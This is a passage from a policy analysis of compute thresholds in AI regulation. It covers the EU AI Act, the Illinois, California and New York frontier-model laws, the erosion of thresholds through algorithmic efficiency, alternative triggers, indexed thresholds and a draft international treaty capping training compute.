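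Technology's Legal Edge reports that if a large model qualifies as general-purpose, the guidelines also treat smaller or more efficient variants made from it as general-purpose. The basic duties therefore apply to those variants regardless of how much compute it took to make them.

### How the Commission can change the threshold

The Commission would change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the law has given it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary, but the article sets no deadline or review interval. The European Commission (2025) says in its FAQ that it must check every year whether to change the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI, but it mentions no such interval for the compute threshold.

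The steps and time limits are in Article 97, which European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates:

1. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments.
2. They have three months to object, and either of them can extend this by another three. One objection is enough to block the act.
3. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

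The procedure therefore takes between a few weeks and six months after the Commission adopts the act. Before that, the Commission drafts the act and consults experts, and Article 97 sets no time limit for either step.

The Commission's power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the five years end, so by about the end of October 2028.

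The official text of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, almost two years after the Act came into force. Regulation 2026/1744, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems, could have revised the threshold but left Article 51, Article 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. Lawmakers rewrote the parts of Article 97 that concern the power to change the threshold, but they kept Article 51(3) on the list and added no review date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models did not change either.

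The same regulation shows roughly how long ordinary legislation takes. The EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, Parliament and the Council approved it in June, and it entered into force on 27 July. Although its drafters considered it urgent, it took more than six months even counting only from the opinion. A delegated act could be quicker if the Commission had already chosen a number.

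Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose identifying high-impact capabilities from benchmark scores instead, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. They recommend having a multidisciplinary group of experts oversee the choice of benchmarks, taking measures to stop companies from deliberately lowering their models' scores, and updating the approach every six months.

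The study's interval for updating benchmarks is too short to suit a delegated act. If the Commission put a list of benchmarks in the act and Parliament asked for the full objection period, the list would be due for an update by the time it took effect. The benchmarks would be easier to keep current if the act set out only the method and left the experts to choose them. The study is advice from outside researchers, so the Joint Research Centre has not necessarily endorsed it.

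### American thresholds

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the 10^26 threshold applied until the Secretary defined them. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which tied that threshold to a particular danger. The lower threshold was still about a thousand times the compute used to train AlphaFold.

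The Commerce Department could have changed both numbers without Congress. But a president can also cancel a predecessor's executive order without Congress, and Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the 10^26 threshold in state law. All three laws follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version that the state Senate passed, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a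 training run.

Illinois also applies a revenue test. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these definitions "materially identical" to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The revenue test determines how much a frontier developer has to do. Under the Illinois bill, every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and pay for a yearly independent audit. The audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's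 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

A developer faces the full duties only if it passes both the compute test and the revenue test, so the revenue test can't compensate for erosion of the compute threshold. The state rules don't apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however much its developer earns. GPT-5 falls outside them for this reason, according to Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. Some critics of compute thresholds would make a company's finances the main trigger instead.

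The states also have no equivalent of the EU's designation. Their definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone, so an efficient model below 10^26 stays outside the law however capable it is. This gap matters more because the Illinois bill's standard for catastrophic risk doesn't rise as other models improve. The standard covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example through expert-level help with a biological weapon. A threshold meant to catch such risks has to fall as methods get better.

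A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The legislature would therefore have to recognise the problem and then pass another law to correct it.

The formal reviews are advisory, so legislatures don't have to act on their recommendations. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and recommends changes to the Legislature. Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report with recommended updates to the state's Act, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2029 as the date of the first one. Legislatures can move quickly, though. New York's has already amended its law once, and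 the law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

Large developers have to review their own rules more often than the states do. Illinois requires them to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The frameworks include the capability thresholds that developers use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds can follow the technology much more closely than a number in a statute can, but only for models whose training compute has already exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

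### Amendment times and erosion times

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Revenue test | Who can change the number | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up to 6 months after adoption; no deadline for starting |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | None | Commission | No objection period |
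| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Secretary of Commerce | Regular updates, with no fixed interval |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the full duties | Legislature, after a yearly review | No deadline |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million for the full duties | Legislature | No deadline |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million for the full duties | Legislature, after yearly reports from 2029 | No deadline |

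If a capability first takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the compute it needs would fall to the EU threshold in 25 months at a 3× reduction per year, 12 months at 10×, and 10 months at 16×. The next table shows the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall during each legal delay at the same three rates.

| Period | Length | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
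| EU objection period | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| EU objection period, extended | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4 |
| EU threshold unchanged, August 2024 to July 2026 | 24 months | 9 | 100 | 256 |
| Illinois, from enactment to the first report | 30 months | 16 | 316 | 1,024 |

The EU's amendment procedure is fast enough for any of these rates. Even at 16× a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of four during the longest objection period, and the Commission could allow for this by setting the new threshold a few times lower. The threshold has eroded much more during the two years without an amendment. At 10× a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when the Act came into force would have taken only 10^24 by July 2026.

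If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP of training compute when Illinois passed its law in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 by the time of the first report. At 10× a year, it would take about 3 × 10^23, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The legislature would still have to pass an amendment after the report to change the threshold.

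## The case against fixed thresholds and the case for keeping them

Legislatures and the European Commission can correct their compute thresholds, though slowly. Critics doubt that corrected thresholds would be much better, because they think training compute is too weak a sign of danger. Defenders concede much of this but reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

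### Whether compute tracks risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast, and that lawmakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also noted that no model then in use met the 10^26 criterion in Biden's order, which she took to mean that regulators were preparing for unforeseen future dangers instead of auditing the harm existing models were doing.

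Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and Cohere published a policy primer based on her essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) attacks two steps in the case for thresholds:

- Regulators treat compute as a sign of capability, but better data, fine-tuning, tools and new designs also raise capability, often with little extra compute.
- They treat capability as a sign of risk, but risk also depends on what is in the training data, how people use the model and how much its developer has worked on safety.

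Cohere contrasts this with medical thresholds for low birth weight, where there is good evidence of how weight relates to harm. The essay and the primer are effectively one source, since Cohere employed Hooker and has a commercial stake in the rules.

The primer's main evidence is a set of small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. But these comparisons are based on parameter count, not training compute. Llama 3.1 8B, the next version of Meta's small model, took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about twice the 5.8 × 10^23 that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites for BLOOM. Cohere also suggested that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. That was true of the American threshold, but four models had already passed the EU's by the end of 2023.

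Later data support the broader criticism better than these examples do, because compute only weakly predicted capability among models released in 2025.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for and misdescribes the regulations that use them. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy, and they think most AI rules should not depend on it. Other laws can then address harm from current models of any size.

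Hooker's point about unpredictable abilities can also support a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI training worldwide, argues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find failures that nobody has thought of. A compute threshold covers a large model whatever it turns out to do. This supports monitoring the largest training runs, but it doesn't help determine where to set the threshold.

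### False alarms and misses

Defenders support the threshold as a first filter. Heim and Koessler would even allow some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues add that the threshold needs an updating mechanism.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a crude filter is acceptable when its mistakes do little harm, as with registration duties, where a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. For rules that restrict how companies may release a model, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can adapt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects using compute figures to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

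But this defence covers only false alarms. Later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, but they can't catch a dangerous model that stays below it, because that model is never tested. Suppose that 60% of dangerous models cross the threshold and the tests recognise 90% of those. Regulators then find 54% of dangerous models, and even perfect tests would find only 60%. As the compute needed to train dangerous models falls, a larger share of them stays below the threshold and goes untested.

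For example, DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which came out weeks later and took about 100 times as much compute to train. A filter at 10^25 FLOP would select the two American models for testing but not R1.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute requirements might fall gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. When they wrote, the standard estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains was 3× a year, and most recent estimates are higher. Progress can also come in jumps, as when DeepSeek turned V3 into the much stronger R1 within about a month and with little extra compute.

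A stronger defence is that the first model with a new danger will usually cross the threshold, even if later copies don't. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most training compute, because the leading companies are committed to scaling up. GPT-5 has since shown that the best model need not be the largest, but Epoch AI estimates that it still took well over 10^25 FLOP to train. This defence therefore supports using thresholds for early warning of new dangers, but not for keeping safeguards on later copies.

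Developers can also avoid the threshold on purpose. Ansari describes a loophole, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled model that falls below the threshold. Closing this loophole requires a law that covers models before release. The Illinois law does this by applying from the start of training.

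Training-compute thresholds also miss the computation a model does when it is used, known as inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by letting it compute for longer on each answer, though a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. Counting inference toward the threshold would be hard because the total would depend on how people use the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the EU Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary approach attaches duties to inference compute.

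### The complaint that thresholds catch too many models

Other researchers worry about the growing number of models above a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that number in five steps:

1. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow 4.1× a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3× growth in their own data and a 3.4× estimate from another forecaster, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
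2. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.
3. They assumed that the largest run of each year would take between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
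5. They drew random models of each size until the compute for that size ran out, and repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

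The early counts fit the forecast reasonably well. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning forecast 23, although they used the actual size of that year's largest model. By mid-April 2025 the count was about 30. Six models in three and a half months is about 21 a year, close to the 22 that the median forecast implies for 2025. Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimates include at least three models from 2025 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4), and three is the bottom of the forecast interval. Outsiders can't properly check the 2026 forecast without compute estimates for that year's closed frontier models.

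If the medians are right, 32 models will cross the EU threshold in 2026 alone. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that organisations that specialise in safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full-time to work on frontier AI. Too many false alarms could therefore take testers' time away from more dangerous models.

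Kumar and Manning say governments can either lighten the duties for less risky models while hiring more staff, or cover fewer models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, this would give the Commission about two more years.

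The proposed alternative is a threshold tied to the largest training run. Every three months, for example, a regulator could identify the largest run to date and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with intervals from 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run gives 6 to 8 models a year, and lowering it to about 1/32 gives 20 to 24.

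The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays steady largely because of the assumptions. In the middle of the assumed range, the largest run takes about 16% of the year's training compute. If 90% of the total goes to models within a factor of ten of that run, that share equals 5.7 runs of the largest size. These models average about 0.4 times the size of the largest if their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there are about 15 of them. Total compute cancels out of this calculation, so its growth alone doesn't change the count. The count would rise if more companies began to train at the largest scale, and fall if one company pulled far ahead.

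A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it would miss more of the efficient models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would have moved the threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2025. GPT-5, released a month later with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, would have been just above it, and Kimi K2.5 far below it six months later. A single wasteful training run, as Grok 4's may have been, can also raise the threshold for everyone.

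### Capability tests

Any threshold is a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts it. The main alternatives to compute measure something closer to the danger or something easier to audit:

| Trigger | What it catches that compute misses | When regulators can know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
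| Training compute | – | Before training | Efficient and distilled models |
| Capability tests | Efficient, distilled and heavily post-trained models | Once there is a model to test | Dangers that nobody tests for |
| Company revenue | Smaller models from large companies | Before training, from the previous year's accounts | New companies with little revenue |
| Research spending | Experiments, and models that a company never releases | Before training, from budgets | Cheap copies by small developers |
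| Number of users | Widely used models of any size | After release | Dangerous models with few users |

Capability is the most natural choice. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

Brundage and colleagues, who propose independent audits of AI companies, define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would have covered Kimi K2.5 even though its training compute was below the EU threshold. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, about 5 points more than OpenAI's o1 had a year earlier.

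Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based on time depends on how fast the field moves. At the current pace, their definition covers models within about 14 points of the leader on the index. If progress slowed by half, it would cover only those within 7. Like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, it also moves with the frontier, so it can drop models that are still dangerous. It leaves out specialised systems that are dangerous in one field but weak in general. For these, they suggest separate thresholds for particular risks.

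The main loss is in timing, because a capability trigger can't protect a model that is still in training. Forecasts from smaller runs, like Meta's for Llama 3.1, need data from the same training recipe, which only the developer has. Heim and Koessler therefore rule out capability tests as a first filter for now, although they regard capability as a better proxy for risk than compute.

Capability tests also need a rule, set in advance, for who must run them. If every developer must test every model, the cost falls on thousands of small projects. If developers test only when they suspect a model is dangerous, a careless developer may never test. A compute threshold is an easy way to decide which models to test, even if it leaves some out.

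### Revenue and research spending

Brundage and colleagues say that triggers based on revenue, spending or compute are more common in regulation than those based on capability because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. A company-based trigger covers everything a large developer makes. It would apply to GPT-5, which falls below the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and to an unreleased teacher model and the models distilled from it. Regulators wouldn't have to decide which runs count towards a model's training, or when a modified model becomes a new one.

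A trigger based on a company's research spending or revenue can also apply earlier than a compute threshold, since the company is already covered when it plans a training run. Research spending is a better measure than revenue, because a company can train a powerful model before it earns much. Under a rule that looks at revenue in the previous calendar year, as the Illinois law does, a company whose sales first pass the limit in 2026 takes on the full duties only in 2027.

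But company-based triggers work badly for catching developers that copy existing capabilities. A fixed dollar threshold erodes faster than a fixed FLOP threshold because chips get cheaper while algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year and chip price-performance improves 1.3×, the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold in about 20 months, while the compute required takes about 25 months to fall that much. Developers that copy also spend less on experiments, so their total research budgets could be smaller still. Spending therefore helps identify who might discover a new danger, but it is a poor guide to who can reproduce a known one.

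A revenue threshold on its own would also cover large companies that do little AI research. A threshold based on research spending avoids this, but regulators would need rules for which staff, chips and experiments count, and a way to check the accounts.

### Combining triggers

The effect of combining conditions depends on whether a model must meet all of them or only one. Requiring all of them reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. It can also worsen erosion, as California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the version that the legislature passed required both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26, a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet the cost condition. If chips became 1.3× cheaper each year,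 a run would need about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP two years later, so the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a given danger fell.

If meeting any one of several conditions is enough to bring a model under a rule, the rule catches models that compute alone would miss but also produces more false alarms. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability evaluations to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used ones, though both are available only late in a model's life. Ansari similarly argues in *Beyond Training* that compute thresholds remain a useful first screen at the training stage but that what happens afterward needs separate rules. The earlier paper on hardware concludes that rules tied only to training compute will need continuous adjustment and will eventually need to be supplemented with measures of capability or outputs.

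Brundage and colleagues also propose that technically expert regulators be able to grant exemptions quickly. This would make a broad set of triggers less burdensome, but exemptions help only with models that are covered unnecessarily. Regulators also need the power to designate models that should be covered but meet none of the numerical conditions, as the European Commission can.

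## Proposals to lower thresholds over time, and where they stop working

Designation lets a regulator cover efficient models one at a time but leaves the compute threshold unchanged. An indexed threshold falls over time, either by a rule written into the law or through regular reviews. Indexing makes sense when lawmakers want to keep covering a fixed danger, such as a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. A threshold meant to track the most capable models has to rise instead.

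### Ways to index a threshold

The simplest design is a schedule:

T(t) = T(0) / g^t

The threshold t years after the law takes effect is T(t) = T(0)/g^t, where T(0) is the initial threshold and g is the yearly efficiency gain that lawmakers expect. With g = 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Developers know years ahead which threshold will apply to a planned run, and regulators don't have to measure anything or act for it to keep falling. The thresholds now in law stay the same unless someone changes them, so the EU's is still 10^25 FLOP, although Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to update it when necessary.

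A schedule for lowering a threshold has to set g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, years in advance, and published estimates range from about 3× to 60×. A falling threshold can also conflict with other rules. In the EU, the lighter duties for general-purpose models start at 10^23 FLOP. If the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach 10^23 in a little over four years, or in two years at a factor of 10. Nearly every general-purpose model would then count as posing systemic risk, and the distinction between the two sets of duties would disappear.

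Regular reviews rely less on forecasting. An expert body estimates C, the compute that the dangerous capability needs now, and the regulator sets a new threshold. Because that threshold has to last until the next revision takes effect, it should start below C:

T = C / g^d

Here d is the number of years until the next revision takes effect, including the time for legal procedures. At 10× a year, a threshold that has to last six months should start about three times below C, one that has to last a year ten times below, and one that has to last three years a thousand times below. With long intervals, the rule either covers many harmless runs just after each revision or misses dangerous ones just before the next. The experts still need to estimate g, but an error in that estimate compounds for only d years.

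Regulators could also choose a test score that indicates danger and set the threshold at the least training compute known to have reached it. Suppose they had chosen GPT-4's score of 126 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which it reached in March 2023 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 131 with 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold would have fallen at least 23-fold in 21 months, or about 6× a year, and regulators would not have had to predict the decline.

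Phi-4 is also a reason for caution, since tuning for tests may have raised its score. One inflated score or underestimated compute figure can lower the threshold for every developer. Because the rule uses the lowest figure on record, new data can't raise the threshold again unless regulators remove the faulty entry. The models that set these records will often be below the threshold, so their developers won't have to report their compute. The threshold also falls only after somebody has trained the efficient model, which by then has avoided regulation.

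The result also depends on how long a model may reason during the test, because extra inference can make up for less training, as *The Inference Gap* (2026) argues. A larger inference budget in the reference test would lead to a lower threshold.

### Adjusting the count instead of the threshold

Instead of lowering the threshold for everyone, regulators could adjust each developer's FLOP count for the efficiency of its methods. Take the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, and suppose regulators had decided that a model trained with that much compute by standard methods was capable enough to warrant a report. A company would then have to report a run if

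e × F > 10^26

where F is the training compute in FLOP and e is the efficiency of the company's methods relative to the standard ones. A run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with e = 3 would count as 1.2 × 10^26, so the company would have to report it. The same run with ordinary methods would stay outside the rule.

This spares less efficient developers, whom a falling threshold would cover. But only the developer can measure e, whereas regulators can check a FLOP count against chip records. The developer would have to train comparison models with an agreed set of standard methods, and it would have a reason to understate the efficiency of its own methods. Small comparison runs would also give the wrong value of e for a large run if a method's gain depends on scale.

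The baseline would need updating too, because methods that are unusual this year may be common in three years. If regulators reset e to 1 for the new methods and kept the threshold at 10^26, models capable enough to have met the threshold before would fall below it. Regulators would have to lower the threshold by the same factor, which would again require choosing an index. For a reporting duty meant to cover the most powerful models of the day, a plain FLOP count is easier to enforce and works about as well.

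### When the index is wrong

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, exactly the compute a dangerous capability requires at the time, and lawmakers divide the threshold by 3 each year. After two years the threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of 16 each year, the capability now takes 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, so the threshold is 28 times too high.

The opposite error is to cut the threshold 16× a year when the compute needed for the capability falls only 3× a year. After two years the threshold is 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, while the capability still takes 1.1 × 10^24. The law then covers every run between those two numbers, although none of them can produce the dangerous model. Training runs the size of those for GPT-3, Chinchilla and Tri-7B would be in this range. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the chips for a run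 at the threshold would cost about $27,000, which a university group could afford.

The table shows the threshold after two years divided by the compute then needed to train a model with the dangerous capability. A value above 1 means developers can train that model without crossing the threshold, and a value below 1 means the law also covers harmless runs.

| Yearly cut | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Requirement falls 3× a year | Requirement falls 10× a year | Requirement falls 16× a year |
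|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 9 | 100 | 256 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1 | 11 | 28 |
| 10× | 10^23 | 1/11 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^22 | 1/28 | 1/2.6 | 1 |

After t years, the threshold is off by a factor of (true rate / assumed rate)^t, so errors compound. A threshold lowered 3× a year when the true rate is 16× is about five times too high after one year and 152 times too high after three. Correcting the rate every year would help more than starting with a slightly better guess. If lawmakers believed the true rate was between 3× and 16×, lowering the threshold about 7× a year would keep it within a factor of about five of the right level after two years.

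Whether to choose a rate in the middle of the estimates depends on what crossing the threshold triggers, because a needless notification burdens a developer far less than a needless ban. Lowering the threshold by a cautious 3× a year would cover few runs unnecessarily, since most estimates put the true rate at 3× or higher. If the true rate were 16×, this threshold would be off by a factor of 28 after two years, compared with 256 for a fixed threshold.

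These proposals assume that regulators know how much compute the capability required at the start. If they set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but the capability required only 10^24, the threshold would stay ten times too high even if it were lowered exactly in step with algorithmic progress.

### A draft treaty with compute limits

Some researchers want governments to ban large training runs, in which case a threshold that is too high or too low would do more harm. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed treaty draft from researchers at MIRI, which also published the 60× estimate of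 catch-up progress. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23, including any further training of models older than the treaty | Ban |
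| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance declaration, approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | No oversight |

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government would give the treaty's technical body the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could allow exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would count either the total number of operations or their half-precision (16-bit) equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers can't lower the count by using less precise numbers.

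The ban would start at a tenth of the EU threshold, above which developers face only extra duties. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, set low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take and because methods will keep improving before the treaty takes effect. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also justifies the conservative numbers by the uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous. If superintelligence would take 10^26 FLOP with the methods of 2025, a limit of 10^24 would hold for about 50 months if efficiency improved 3× a year, but only about 20 months at 16×.

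The limit on post-training would have more effect than its size suggests. DeepSeek used roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1, by Epoch AI's estimates, so the draft would have banned that step. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and many of them were open. The treaty couldn't stop people from using these models, so it would prevent large improvements to them instead.

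The draft has no formula for lowering the limits. The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body would test models trained below the limits to see what a given amount of compute could achieve and whether the limits needed to change. All parties would meet every three years to review the treaty, and the council could amend it between meetings.

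Thirty days is short enough even for the fast estimates, since at 16× a year the compute requirement falls by only a fifth in that time. The veto is the bigger weakness. Scher and colleagues value the need for consensus because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also lets either government restore the old, higher limit after thirty days by refusing to approve the lower one. If the lower limit stayed in force by default, one government could block only a return to the higher limit.

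They also acknowledge that the treaty would have large downsides. Countries would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might see sensitive information. They accept these downsides because they think unrestricted development carries a serious chance of human extinction. Readers who consider extinction much less likely will probably think the treaty is not worth the downsides. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

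### The hardware floor

Even a perfect index eventually stops working, because the dangerous run becomes small enough for hardware that no government can monitor. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion half-precision operations per second. At 40% use, about the rate Meta achieved in training Llama 3.1, one chip running for a year delivers

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

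If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would be within reach of that one chip in about six years. The next table lists the times for larger clusters and faster improvement.

| Cluster, running for a year | FLOP delivered | Years until it can match a 10^25 run, at 3× a year | At 6× | At 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
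| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10^23 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 H100s | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10^25 | Already can | Already can | Already can |

The 16-chip row matters most for the draft treaty, which would allow clusters of up to that size (costing about $500,000 in 2025) to operate outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that an undeclared run on 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles chip speed. Each chip then delivers about 2.5 times as much compute as in the table, which shortens the table's times by ten months at 3× a year and by four months at 16×.

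Chips improve too. If a dollar buys 1.3× more computing each year and efficiency improves 3× a year, it would take a little under five years, instead of six, before today's price of one H100 could buy enough computing for the same capability.

Several things could make the real times longer. A single H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to train a very large model efficiently, and few people would wait a year for one run. Some efficiency gains also seem to shrink in small runs. The rates come from a few years of data, so extending them over a thousandfold fall in compute is risky. The table is therefore only a rough guide to when monitoring might fail.

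Each cut in the threshold makes monitoring harder, well before a single chip is enough to reach it. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,300 H100s, one of 10^24 takes 330, and one of 10^23 takes 33. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce, although they say it might have to fall to eight.

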